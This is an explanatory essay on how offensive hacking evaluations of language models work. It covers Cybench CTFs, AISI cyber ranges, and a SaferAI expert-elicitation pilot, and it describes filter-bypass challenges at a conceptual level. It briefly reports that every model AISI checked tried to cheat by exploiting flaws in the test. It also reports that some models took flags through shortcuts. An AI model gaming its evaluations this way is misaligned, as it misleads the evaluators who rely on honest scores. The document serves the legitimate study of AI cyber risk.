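# From Restricted Tests to Real Attacks: What Language Models' Hacking Scores Show About Offensive Capability

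## What do hacking tests measure, and what is inferred from them?

Offensive cyber evaluations test how well language models can attack computers. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce prose and computer code. Model developers, security firms, university groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run the tests. Evaluators cannot let a model attack a working bank or hospital, so they build substitutes, which range from a puzzle on a single server to a simulated company network. From the results, they try to judge what a criminal gang or a hostile state could do with the model, which they have not observed. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call the distance between test results and what real attackers could do the inference gap,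 and the cybersecurity experts in their pilot study disagreed widely about its size.

### The agent, the scaffold and the flag

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and gives it another turn. A model that runs commands, reads the results and decides its next step in this way is called an agent. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the agent reads its memory and writes a response that contains a command. The scaffold runs the command on a Linux machine and adds the output to the agent's memory. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns. In the main set-up, the memory held only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges, and an agent working without hints had 15 turns.

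These choices by evaluators can change a model's score even though the model stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their standard scaffold with one that offered a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving seven of 40 tasks to eight, while GPT-4o fell from seven to four. The change seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hindered GPT-4o, though the numbers are small and some of the difference may be chance. Elicitation is the general term for the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and budget to bring out what a model can do.

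The task is most often a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver must find a weakness in a program or server and use it to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. One CTF in Cybench uses a small web server whose login page requires a one-time password. The agent receives the server's address and a copy of its source code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. It must find two weaknesses in the code and use them against the live server. The agent scores 1 for submitting the correct flag and 0 otherwise.

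Scoring only complete solutions misses much partial skill, so Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into short questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and gave credit for each correct answer. OpenAI's o1-preview earned 46.8% of this partial credit on average but solved only 10% of the tasks unaided.

In a restricted-environment challenge, the solver must work through a deliberately limited interpreter, shell or input filter. Cybench includes several, such as a Python program that rejects most of what the solver might type and a website behind a firewall that blocks suspicious requests. These challenges attract attention because real systems also confine programs and filter input, so solving one looks like a small version of a real break-in.

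### Cybench and first solve time

Cybench consists of 40 CTF tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploiting faulty programs, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form) and miscellaneous problems. Cybench's most useful feature is that it measures difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed during the contest, rather than by the points that organisers usually assign in advance by judgement. First solve times range from 2 minutes for the easiest task to 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest.

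First solve time also tracked how hard tasks were for models. None of the eight models in the 2024 study solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes without hints, while at least some attempts succeeded on 73% of tasks at or below 11 minutes. Those scores are now out of date. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's own expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025.

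First solve time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It depends on who entered the contest, and Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that times from different competitions are hard to compare. The experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted added that a long time may reflect tedium, or the need for one piece of specialised knowledge, rather than deep technical difficulty. This matters especially for restricted-environment challenges, which have long solve times, at 123 minutes for the Python filter and 330 for the firewall. Such tasks may be easier than these times suggest for a model that was trained on a wide range of text and is not slowed by tedium.

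### Solving once and solving reliably

A model reported to have solved a task may have succeeded in one of ten attempts or in all ten. Evaluators often report pass@k, which AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that the model solved at least once in k attempts. Even a small increase in k can raise the score. GPT-4o solved five of the 40 Cybench tasks with one attempt, and seven when Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three.

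If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model with a 10% chance per try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But real attempts are rarely independent. A model that lacks an idea the task requires will fail every time, so using a model's average score as p overstates how much repeated attempts help.

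Which figure matters depends on the attack. An attacker who can keep retrying undetected needs only one success, while one whose first clumsy attempt sets off an alarm needs to succeed reliably. The models tested in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated attack environments, had trouble with both reliability and stealth. Their results varied across repeated runs, and they triggered honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to expose intruders.

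### Cyber ranges, hardened networks and defended networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which evaluators can test a multi-step attack. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks with a sequential chain of vulnerabilities, where the attacker starts with access to the network. An attack on a range is longer than a CTF and also requires the agent to find out which machines exist, carry stolen passwords from one to the next, and recover when a route closes. The abstract of *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes this as chaining different kinds of capability across long sequences of actions. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts.

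The Last Ones simulates a weakly defended company. Other ranges are harder to attack, but "well defended" can describe either a hardened network or a defended one. A hardened network has strong security settings and automated protection, whether or not anyone is watching it. A defended network has people or systems that detect an attack and respond while it is under way.

AISI's range Zero Energy is hardened but had no active defenders. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise, and both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched them and neither a human nor an AI responded to the intrusion.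 Evidence about defended networks has to come from work such as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which runs an attacking agent on the same infrastructure with and without AI defenders, so that any difference in the agent's success comes from the defenders' response.

### Three inferences

People who move from a test result to a statement about danger usually make three inferences, often in one breath:

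1. from one task to other tasks that need the same skill;
2. from single tasks to complete attacks;
3. from complete attacks to what attackers achieve per month or per dollar.

Each is a claim about transfer, meaning that success in one setting comes with success in a different and usually broader one. Each claim needs its own evidence, as the example of a hypothetical model, M, illustrates.

Evaluators give M a restricted-environment challenge, and M retrieves the flag in nine of ten attempts. They then write twenty new challenges of the same kind, with different filters and programming languages, and M solves sixteen. The inference to similar tasks holds, though it could have failed, since M might have seen a published solution to the original challenge in its training data. Zhang and colleagues cite a real case where this kind of failure appears to have happened. A version of Claude 3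 beat the median human score on the 2022 final of a student competition but scored zero on the 2023 final, which took place after its training data ended.

Next the evaluators put M on a range with 30 steps. M gets through the restricted shell on the first machine every time. Then it loses track of a password it found earlier, keeps trying the same closed route, and never gets past step nine. Its skill with restricted shells is real and general, but it does not lead to a complete attack. Even an agent without these weaknesses would finish only about one run in five if it succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could not retry. Retries improve those odds a lot, so noticing and recovering from failures may matter more than skill at any single step.

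Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 single challenges (91%) and averaged 59% on scenarios that require a full attack workflow. The first figure counts challenges solved at least once and the second is an average success rate, so part of the drop may come from the change of statistic rather than from the longer attacks.

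Suppose that M's developers repair its memory, and M then completes the range in four of ten runs at $200 a run. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For M it is $500. A criminal group that carries out four intrusions a month then replaces a hired specialist with M. Each attack costs the group less, but it still carries out four the next month, because the criminals who sell it initial access have a limited supply and only two people handle its ransom negotiations. A lower cost per attack therefore doesn't always mean more attacks per month.

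Uplift is the difference that access to a model makes to what an attacker achieves. A range run by an unaided agent does not measure it. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not test how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute on the remaining obstacles between a range result and effective use: the developer's safeguards and monitoring, the need to gain initial access, and the need to avoid or outpace a security team. A model with poor test scores can also provide uplift. For example, a model that fails every range might still increase a gang's takings by writing fraudulent emails in a language that none of the gang's members speaks.

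### What a success proves and what a failure proves

In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI concluded from the completed runs on The Last Ones that the model is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended systems without human help once it has network access. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial equipment, but AISI concluded almost nothing about industrial attacks from this failure because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

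A model that solves a hacking task shows at least that much ability under the test's conditions, but a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the ability. The scaffold may suit the model badly, a software bug may make the task unsolvable, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds, as two Claude models sometimes did in the Cybench study.

Of the reasons a score can understate a model's ability, evaluators have the best measurements for too small a budget. They count budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested completed The Last Ones on less than 30 million. It also estimates time horizons, meaning how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success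 rate falls below 80%. For the strongest models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. If a score is still climbing when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. It also described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

A success is reliable evidence of a minimum level of capability only if the test is sound. A model can reach the goal by exploiting a flaw in the exercise, and AISI reports that every model it has checked for this kind of cheating attempted it. A setup error can also let a model skip part of the intended attack. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so their success is evidence about an attacker who starts further inside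 than the designers intended. A success also shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions, which for Zero Energy included disabled safeguards and no one responding to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

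Additional evidence can make a model's failure more informative. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every Cybench task, which rules out broken tasks as an explanation for failure. On a healthcare benchmark, AISI saw all the models' scores level off within its usual budget, so more spending would probably not have changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt, while two newer models solved it repeatedly. This is good evidence of a gap between the models, though it doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with a larger budget or better tools.

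## What do experts conclude when a model solves a restricted-environment challenge?

In early 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks, three of them restricted-environment challenges, and asked for numerical estimates of how much a model that could solve them would help a criminal group. Murray and colleagues published the results that March. The study was a small pilot with many weaknesses, most of which its authors point out. But unlike most studies of this kind, it includes the experts' individual estimates and many of their reasons, so readers can check where the numbers came from.

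### The scenario and the question

In the pilot, the experts judged only one stage of a longer attack, the chance that a cybercrime group successfully develops and deploys malware. Murray and colleagues chose this stage because making malware is close to ordinary programming, for which benchmarks exist. In the full scenario, the group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems and installs malware. It then moves to other machines and gains administrator rights, which it uses to steal data or money or to collect a ransom. Murray and colleagues split this scenario into six components: how many groups try it, how often each tries, the chance of success at three successive stages (phishing, malware and final objectives), and the damage from each successful attack.

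For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of creating malware with help from a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without a model at 25%, so an answer of 35% means that the model adds ten percentage points. The experts had to assume that the phishing had already worked and that the group had full access to the model's abilities. The group could use the model in any way, from simple chat to a complete agent.

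The question did not specify how strong the company's defences were, how skilled the average group is with language models, or how long the group had, and the experts asked about all three. It also did not specify whether the model solves the task every time or only once in several tries. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were filling these gaps with different assumptions, so part of the disagreement they recorded may come from different readings of the question rather than different views of the risk.

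### The five tasks

Murray and colleagues looked for offensive tasks that had some connection to making malware and ranged from easy to hard. The two easiest are ordinary CTFs. It Has Begun (first solve time of 7 minutes) gives the solver a malicious script with two pieces of a flag hidden inside. Network Tools (42 minutes) requires the solver to exploit a memory error in a small program.

The other three are restricted-environment challenges:

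- **Unbreakable (123 minutes).** A short Python program runs whatever the user types as code, but first refuses any input that contains one of a long list of characters and words. The solver has to write something that the filter accepts and that still reads a file.
- **Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes).** Pickle is a Python format for saving objects to a file and rebuilding them later. A malicious file can make a program run commands during the rebuilding, so the challenge's author replaced the usual loader with one that blocks most operations. The solver has to get a command to run with the operations that remain.
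- **Frog WAF (330 minutes).** A website written in Java sits behind a web application firewall (WAF), which turns away requests that match a list of suspicious patterns. The solver has to get a working command through the firewall and then find a flag file with a random name.

All three require detailed knowledge of how a programming language works internally. The filter blocks the usual ways of doing something simple, such as opening a file, so the solver has to do it with the few parts of the language still allowed.

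The three restricted tasks are also the three hardest, so the pilot cannot separate the effect of restriction from that of difficulty. An expert who gave a high estimate for Frog WAF may have thought that attackers need to get past filters, or only that a model able to solve such a hard task must be good at many things. A hard task without a filter would have helped distinguish these two reasons. Cybench's longest task, a cryptography problem, is one, but Murray and colleagues left out the tasks that took longer than Frog WAF because they were less relevant to malware.

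The experts read summaries of the tasks and did not attempt them. The team wrote the summaries with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of Cybench's creators reviewed them. Their wording may have influenced the experts. The summaries of It Has Begun and Unbreakable list "basic" skills, while the summary of Frog WAF lists "advanced" techniques and a "sophisticated" firewall. One expert found Pickle Jail very impressive "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage".

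### Fifteen minutes per task

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a form of Delphi study in which experts give numerical estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise. The experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they do not have to agree. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

Each task took 15 minutes. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading the summary and entering a first estimate in a spreadsheet, with a short reason. They then had five minutes to look at their peers' estimates and discuss them with a moderator, and two and a half minutes to enter a final figure. The online workshop lasted two hours.

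IDEA has a reasonable record elsewhere. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, it has helped experts predict accurately which research findings would replicate, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that it performed well against prediction markets in early studies. This record is a reason to think the procedure sensible. But researchers can check a replication prediction by repeating the experiment, and they can't check the pilot's answers in the same way. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi*, nobody can observe the probability that an attacker with given capabilities will succeed, and any single attack is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

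The pilot also used a light version of the protocol. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure, which is difficult in a live conversation among three or four people. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study from natural resource management, each expert gave a lower and an upper estimate as well as a best guess. The pilot's appendix has only a single percentage for each round. Single percentages can exaggerate disagreement, because an expert who answers 38% but would accept anything from 20% to 70% hardly disagrees with one who answers 65%. SaferAI's later *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) keeps IDEA but asks for ranges and spreads the two rounds over a longer period.

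The sample was very small. Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and nine took part, including Pierre-François Gimenez, a co-author of the paper. Two of the nine left after the first hour. Murray and colleagues report that seven experts gave estimates for every task and that they excluded two for misreading the question. Their appendix lists seven experts for the first two tasks and five for the last three. These counts are consistent if the appendix omits the two excluded experts, leaving seven at the start and five after the early departures. So the pilot's evidence on restricted-environment challenges comes from five people. For comparison, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which asked similar questions about biology, drew on 46 subject experts and 22 general forecasters.

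### Two groups, two answers

The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep discussion manageable, and showed both groups the same material. They separated experts from the same organisation and mixed the public and private sectors in each group. The table gives the average final estimate for each task, calculated from the appendix.

| Task | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Difference (points) |
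|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The groups almost agreed on the easiest task but were 34 percentage points apart on the hardest. Group A thought a model able to solve Frog WAF would nearly triple the criminals' chance of success from the 25% baseline, while group B thought it would raise that chance by about half.

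Murray and colleagues combined the groups and concluded that the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that one solving all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The second range summarizes the experts' views poorly, because none of their five final estimates for Frog WAF (38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%) falls inside it. The average of those estimates, 58%, also depends on how many people from each group stayed to the end. With two from group A and three from group B, holding the same opinions, it would have been about 52%.

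The five estimates are also not independent, and the pilot arguably has two opinions about restricted challenges, one from each group. Group B's two remaining experts gave identical final answers on each of the last three tasks. In group A, one expert first gave 40% for Pickle Jail, saw that the others had written 55% and 60%, and moved to 55%. An expert in group B explained in the notes on Frog WAF that the discussion had changed the criterion from whether the task was hard to whether it was "representative of a real network environment". The new criterion may well be better, but group A didn't hear the argument for it.

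Discussion also did some good. One expert lowered their estimate for It Has Begun, the easiest task, from 75% to 30%. The first figure probably came from a misreading, the kind of problem IDEA's discussion stage is meant to catch.

Some participants also reported feeling inclined to raise their estimate with each task, because they saw the tasks in order of first solve time. Group B's answers are consistent with this upward bias, since both of its remaining experts raised their estimates on every task, by between 1.5 and 5 points. Group A's answers fit less well. The average among the three members who stayed to the end fell from about 42% for Network Tools to 39% for Unbreakable, although the first solve time had tripled. Across all five experts, the average barely changed between these two tasks, from 36% to 35%. The experts were evidently willing to ignore the order when a task didn't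 impress them. A later study could measure the bias by giving each expert the tasks in a random order.

### Do the experts' reasons hold up?

The numbers can't be checked against an outcome, so the reasons behind them matter more. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical ability, so a model that can solve complex problems would help them a lot. It also argued that the harder tasks come close to real malware development. Group B replied, in effect, that CTFs are isolated technical problems, whereas real malware development is messy and involves many connected ones. The individual notes contain more specific arguments.

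#### Working under tight constraints

One expert in group A thought that a model that could work in an environment as restricted as Unbreakable's could help attackers spread inside a network and avoid its defences. This expert gave Unbreakable 45%, the highest final estimate for that task.

In SaferAI's scenario, spreading inside a network is among the final objectives, which come after the stage the experts were judging. Counting the benefit at the malware stage and again at the later stage would overstate the model's effect. It is also unclear that skill with filters is what attackers lack. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of malware that spreads by itself, finds that the main bottleneck is developing "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action by the user and give the attacker a high level of control. Getting a line of code past the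 filter in a purpose-built Python program requires far less than that. Worms are a special case, though, because a human intruder with stolen passwords can move around a network without such an exploit.

The argument about avoiding defences is more relevant, because the stage included deploying the malware. Another member of group A suggested that the techniques behind Unbreakable could help to disguise malicious code. The two problems are similar, since both involve writing code that does its job without containing what a filter looks for. But Unbreakable's filter only rejects bad input and allows another attempt, while security software on a company's machines may raise an alarm after the first. A third member of group A had already made a similar point about Network Tools, writing that a model with the skill needed for that challenge would not help with evading detection software.

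For the two hardest tasks, the experts made a better argument, that the restrictions themselves are common. One wrote that blocklists and similar layers of protection appear in many other systems, and another that web application firewalls are more widespread than pickle loaders. If so, a model that can solve Frog WAF has worked against a kind of defence that companies use. In this scenario, however, the group has already got in by phishing. The skill would be more useful to criminals who attack a company through its website, and the experts were not asked about them.

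#### Well-known tricks

The expert who made the point about detection software was sceptical of Unbreakable for another reason. Much has been written about how to escape restricted Python programs, and solving one such puzzle does not mean that a model can handle "other, more useful, tasks".

Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from competitions whose organisers had published the challenges with detailed write-ups. In 2024 they chose recent tasks, nearly half of them newer than the training data of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a model released in 2026 could have been trained on solutions to all of them. A model may therefore solve Unbreakable by reproducing a solution from its training data.

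Whether a model's reliance on recall reduces the danger depends on what the criminals need. Recall is useful to them if they need help applying known techniques they have never learnt, but a recalled solution is little evidence that the model could get past an unfamiliar filter. The pilot's question was about a group that succeeds a quarter of the time without help, and that success rate doesn't show which kind of help the group needs.

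#### Tedious rather than hard

Two members of group A suspected that Unbreakable's first solve time overstated its difficulty, one of them because the task was tedious.

Later evidence supports their general point that human solve times are an unreliable guide to how hard tasks are for models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers four models that anyone can download and run, some of which solved a larger share of Cybench's hard tasks than of its medium ones. A long first solve time on a single task may reflect boredom or bad luck in a contest, but the 2024 results showed that first solve times were still informative across the whole benchmark.

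The implications for attackers are less clear. The expert who called Unbreakable tedious thought the previous model, whose hardest task was Network Tools, could be more useful for making malware. That expert gave Unbreakable the lower estimate (40% against 45%). But getting malware to run on a stranger's computer normally involves trying many variants until one works, and a model can do this quickly. So even if the objection weakens the case that a success shows deep skill, the success may still be useful to a criminal.

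#### Isolated problems and messy ones

Group B's main argument has support from Zhang and colleagues, who made the benchmark. They write that a CTF typically demonstrates a single skill in a self-contained way, although they think carefully chosen CTFs can still be effective proxies for real hacking.

Attackers have also failed to take up impressive demonstrations before. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) describe a decade of research on adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly so that a model misreads them. The first major paper on the subject had more than 18,000 citations, yet they could find no documented case of criminals using the technique in its mathematical form to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a face-recognition camera did something simpler, such as wearing a mask. Lukošiūtė and Swanda both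 took part in the SaferAI workshop. They worked for the same company, so the workshop's rule about colleagues would have put them in different groups. This is a small hint that the split between the groups did not simply follow prior beliefs.

The precedent has limits. Attackers already had easier ways to do what adversarial examples do, but a model that writes working code gives them something they would otherwise have to learn or buy. Evaluators can also now use cyber ranges, such as those in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, to test whether single skills combine into a complete attack. In March 2025, group B could reasonably treat a good CTF score as weak evidence about messy work because there was little other evidence. An expert who gives the same answer today also has to explain the range results.

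#### Criminals who cannot use the model well

Group B also thought that few criminals know how to set up a model with an effective framework, roughly what evaluators call a scaffold. In a note beside the Pickle Jail estimate, one member wrote that building tools around language models is still hard.

Scaffolds do matter. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested one mid-range model with different scaffolds, and treats the choice of scaffold as the more important factor once the model is fixed. A criminal group that chose a poor scaffold would get less out of the same model than an evaluator does. But the group doesn't have to build its own scaffold. Zhang and colleagues released their agent's code along with the benchmark, reasoning that similar tools were already public. This part of group B's case seems likely to weaken over time, since each published scaffold leaves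 attackers less to build themselves.

#### How skilled is the criminal?

Much of the disagreement arose because the experts pictured different attackers. Group A pictured criminals with limited skills, who have much to gain from a model's help. Yet two of its members gave low estimates for It Has Begun, reasoning that an attacker who already succeeds a quarter of the time would have those skills anyway. Both views can be right, because a model's value depends on the gap between its skills and its user's. A model that solves Unbreakable saves time for a group that could already write its own filter bypass. It may make new attacks possible for a less skilled group, or it may produce output that the group can't use.

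The pilot gave a success rate for the criminals but didn't describe their skills, so each expert had to supply their own description. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a human uplift study commissioned by AISI, addresses this problem more directly and focuses on people less skilled than expert offensive researchers.

### Cybench scores since the pilot

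When the experts gave their answers, a model that could reliably solve restricted-environment challenges was hypothetical. Murray and colleagues based their view of current models on a joint evaluation by the US and UK AI safety institutes, published in December 2024. Of the 14 tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes, the five models tested, including OpenAI's o1, solved at least 11 on every attempt. They solved only a few tasks with longer first solve times. These results place them between It Has Begun and Network Tools on the pilot's scale, and the estimate of 30–35% is based on that position.

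That estimate is now out of date. *CT0* (2026) reports results on 33 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each, a limit of 300 interactions and a budget of $40 per challenge. Over two years the best systems went from solving under 20% to more than 80%. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33, and alias3, a specialised security model, solved 28. According to AI World, Claude Mythos Preview reached 100% on the first attempt, and Anthropic had already declared the benchmark saturated in its documentation for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 100% score covers only the 35 of 40 tasks that Anthropic runs.

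Weaker models still do much worse. The four in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of the 40 tasks, even with ten attempts at each. The report takes these scores as a sign of the limits of frontier models in general, but the strongest models' results contradict that. The scores do show that a criminal's choice of model makes a large difference.

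The experts' estimate of a 40–65% chance that a criminal group creates its malware doesn't apply directly to the strongest models now on the pilot's scale. The experts were asked to imagine a model for which Frog WAF was the hardest solvable task, and a model that has solved the whole benchmark can presumably do harder tasks than the benchmark contains. If the experts were right about Frog WAF, their figures would be closer to a minimum for such a model. Experts today would also have much better evidence. AI World adds that Mythos reportedly found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in real systems, which bears on criminal use more directly than any puzzle.

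Placing a model on the scale is not straightforward even when it solves only part of Cybench. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which contains SaferAI's later risk models, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) took Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of about 48% and assumed it had solved the easiest 48% of the tasks by first solve time. They also tried a method based on separate scores for each difficulty level (about 99% on easy tasks, 50% on medium and 14% on hard) and took 21 minutes as the limit. But when a model solves some hard tasks and fails half the medium ones, no single limit separates the tasks it can solve from those it can't. If the few hard tasks it solves are the restricted ones, rating it by the hardest task it can solve will make it look much more capable in general than it is.

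### Would more challenges settle the disagreement?

Murray and colleagues conclude from the split between the groups that building more CTFs won't help. Both groups had the same information about what the model could do, but they disagreed about what it meant for an attack (the inference gap), and another set of CTF scores would not settle that disagreement.

The numbers support this claim if group B is right. Group B's average rose by only 11 points between the easiest task and the hardest, while the two groups were 34 points apart on Frog WAF alone. Learning exactly which tasks a model can solve would then change the risk estimate far less than learning which group reasons correctly. If group A is right, CTF scores are very informative, since its average rose by more than 40 points over the same range. So the claim is right about using CTFs to resolve the dispute, but it goes too far if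 it means that CTF scores have no value for estimating risk. It also applies mainly to more CTFs of the same kind, since the group B expert who wanted tasks to be representative of a real network would presumably revise their estimate after a test that was.

Panels of language models cannot settle the matter either. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot with panels of five simulated experts, each with a different professional background. GPT-5.1's panel was 5 points away from group A on average, much closer than the two human groups were to each other (16.6 points), and Claude Opus 4.1's panel gave even higher estimates. The closeness to group A may only mean that the model shares that group's assumption that difficulty is a good guide to danger. Like the human experts, the simulated experts could also see their earlier answers, so they may have shared any tendency to raise the estimate with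 each task. The panels differed most from the humans on Unbreakable, for which they estimated 51–61% and the humans 30–39%. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the human experts may have recognised that the task's first solve time was inflated; if so, the models failed to make a correction that the humans made.

Experts could also estimate risk without a benchmark task. Commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about SaferAI's work, one reader guessed that experts would do better if they learned everything a model can do and then estimated the annual risk. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, replied that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. He was less sure that this advantage remains when an analyst has to combine many narrow answers into one figure. The pilot only partly supports his first point. Its question was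 about as narrow as such questions get, covering one stage of one attack with one puzzle as evidence, and the experts agreed within each group but not between groups.

The direct approach would at least prevent an expert from reading too much into a puzzle like Unbreakable, since the puzzle would be one item in a long list of evidence. But it would hide the expert's reasons, because nobody can see whether a single figure for annual risk rests on a belief about filters, criminals' skills or company defences. The narrow question made it possible to notice, for instance, that an expert was counting a benefit at the wrong stage of the attack.

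Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to the harm in question, and their main example is uplift studies. They also suggest combining methods with unrelated weaknesses, so that one method is unlikely to repeat another's error, and studying why experts disagree about whether a test is valid. A simple way to study that disagreement would be to bring groups A and B together and ask each what result would change its mind. Group B's notes partly answer this, because its members wanted to see a model deal with a realistic network and many connected problems. Group A's case depends on whether the ability to solve a difficult restricted challenge extends to other reasoning tasks, as one of its members expected when giving Frog WAF 70%. Researchers can test that by giving models problems they have not seen before.

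## Is a solved challenge evidence of a general skill?

Expecting a model that solves Frog WAF to do well on other reasoning tasks assumes that it solved the challenge by reasoning, but there are other ways to obtain a flag. Since SaferAI's pilot, researchers have examined how models get their flags, whether they still succeed on unfamiliar challenges, and whether training on some challenges improves results on others. Most flags come from real attacks, but it is less certain how far the skill behind them extends.

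### Four explanations for a flag

A model that submits the correct flag for Unbreakable, the challenge with the filtered Python program, may have worked out what the filter lets through, which is the skill the challenge tests. It may instead have reproduced a published solution from its training data, or found a shortcut, such as a copy of the flag that someone left in a readable file. Or it may have tried ideas more or less at random until one worked, and would fail if it started again.

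Evaluators can tell whether an agent solved a challenge through the intended skill, a shortcut, recall of a published solution or luck, but they need several tests. A shortcut usually shows up in the trace, which is the log of the agent's commands, their output and its written reasoning, because the flag appears without an attack before it. Recall should fail on a challenge that nobody has published. A lucky success should rarely recur when evaluators repeat the attempt many times. An agent with the intended skill should pass all three tests.

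Luck is the simplest to measure. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, gave models eight tries at each of 50 computer-generated cryptography challenges. When it could run code, OpenAI's o3 solved 92% of them at least once but only 38% at least five times. A model with the same 30% chance of solving every challenge would score about 94% and 6% on these measures, so o3 was probably reliable on some challenges and erratic on others. It also often ran into content moderation and got confused about whether it had permission to run code, so some of its failures had little to do with cryptography.

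### How models obtained 1,056 flags

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, looked for shortcuts. They ran three models from American developers (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2) on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks: Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and Cybench. All six models used the same scaffold, and each attempt was capped at $3. They dropped 47 of the 1,435 runs as unusable, and the rest produced 1,056 correct flags to explain.

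Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, independently reviewed every trace. They labelled each step with its attack stage and technique, and identified the first step that actually attacked the target. If the flag came from the target after that step, the study counted it as the result of an executed attack. If the flag first appeared in the tested model's reasoning, human reviewers decided where it had come from.

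The table shows the results according to the Claude judge. The number of executed attacks, the last row and the smaller percentages are derived from the study's other figures.

| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in its reasoning, as humans confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Flag exposed, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
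| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

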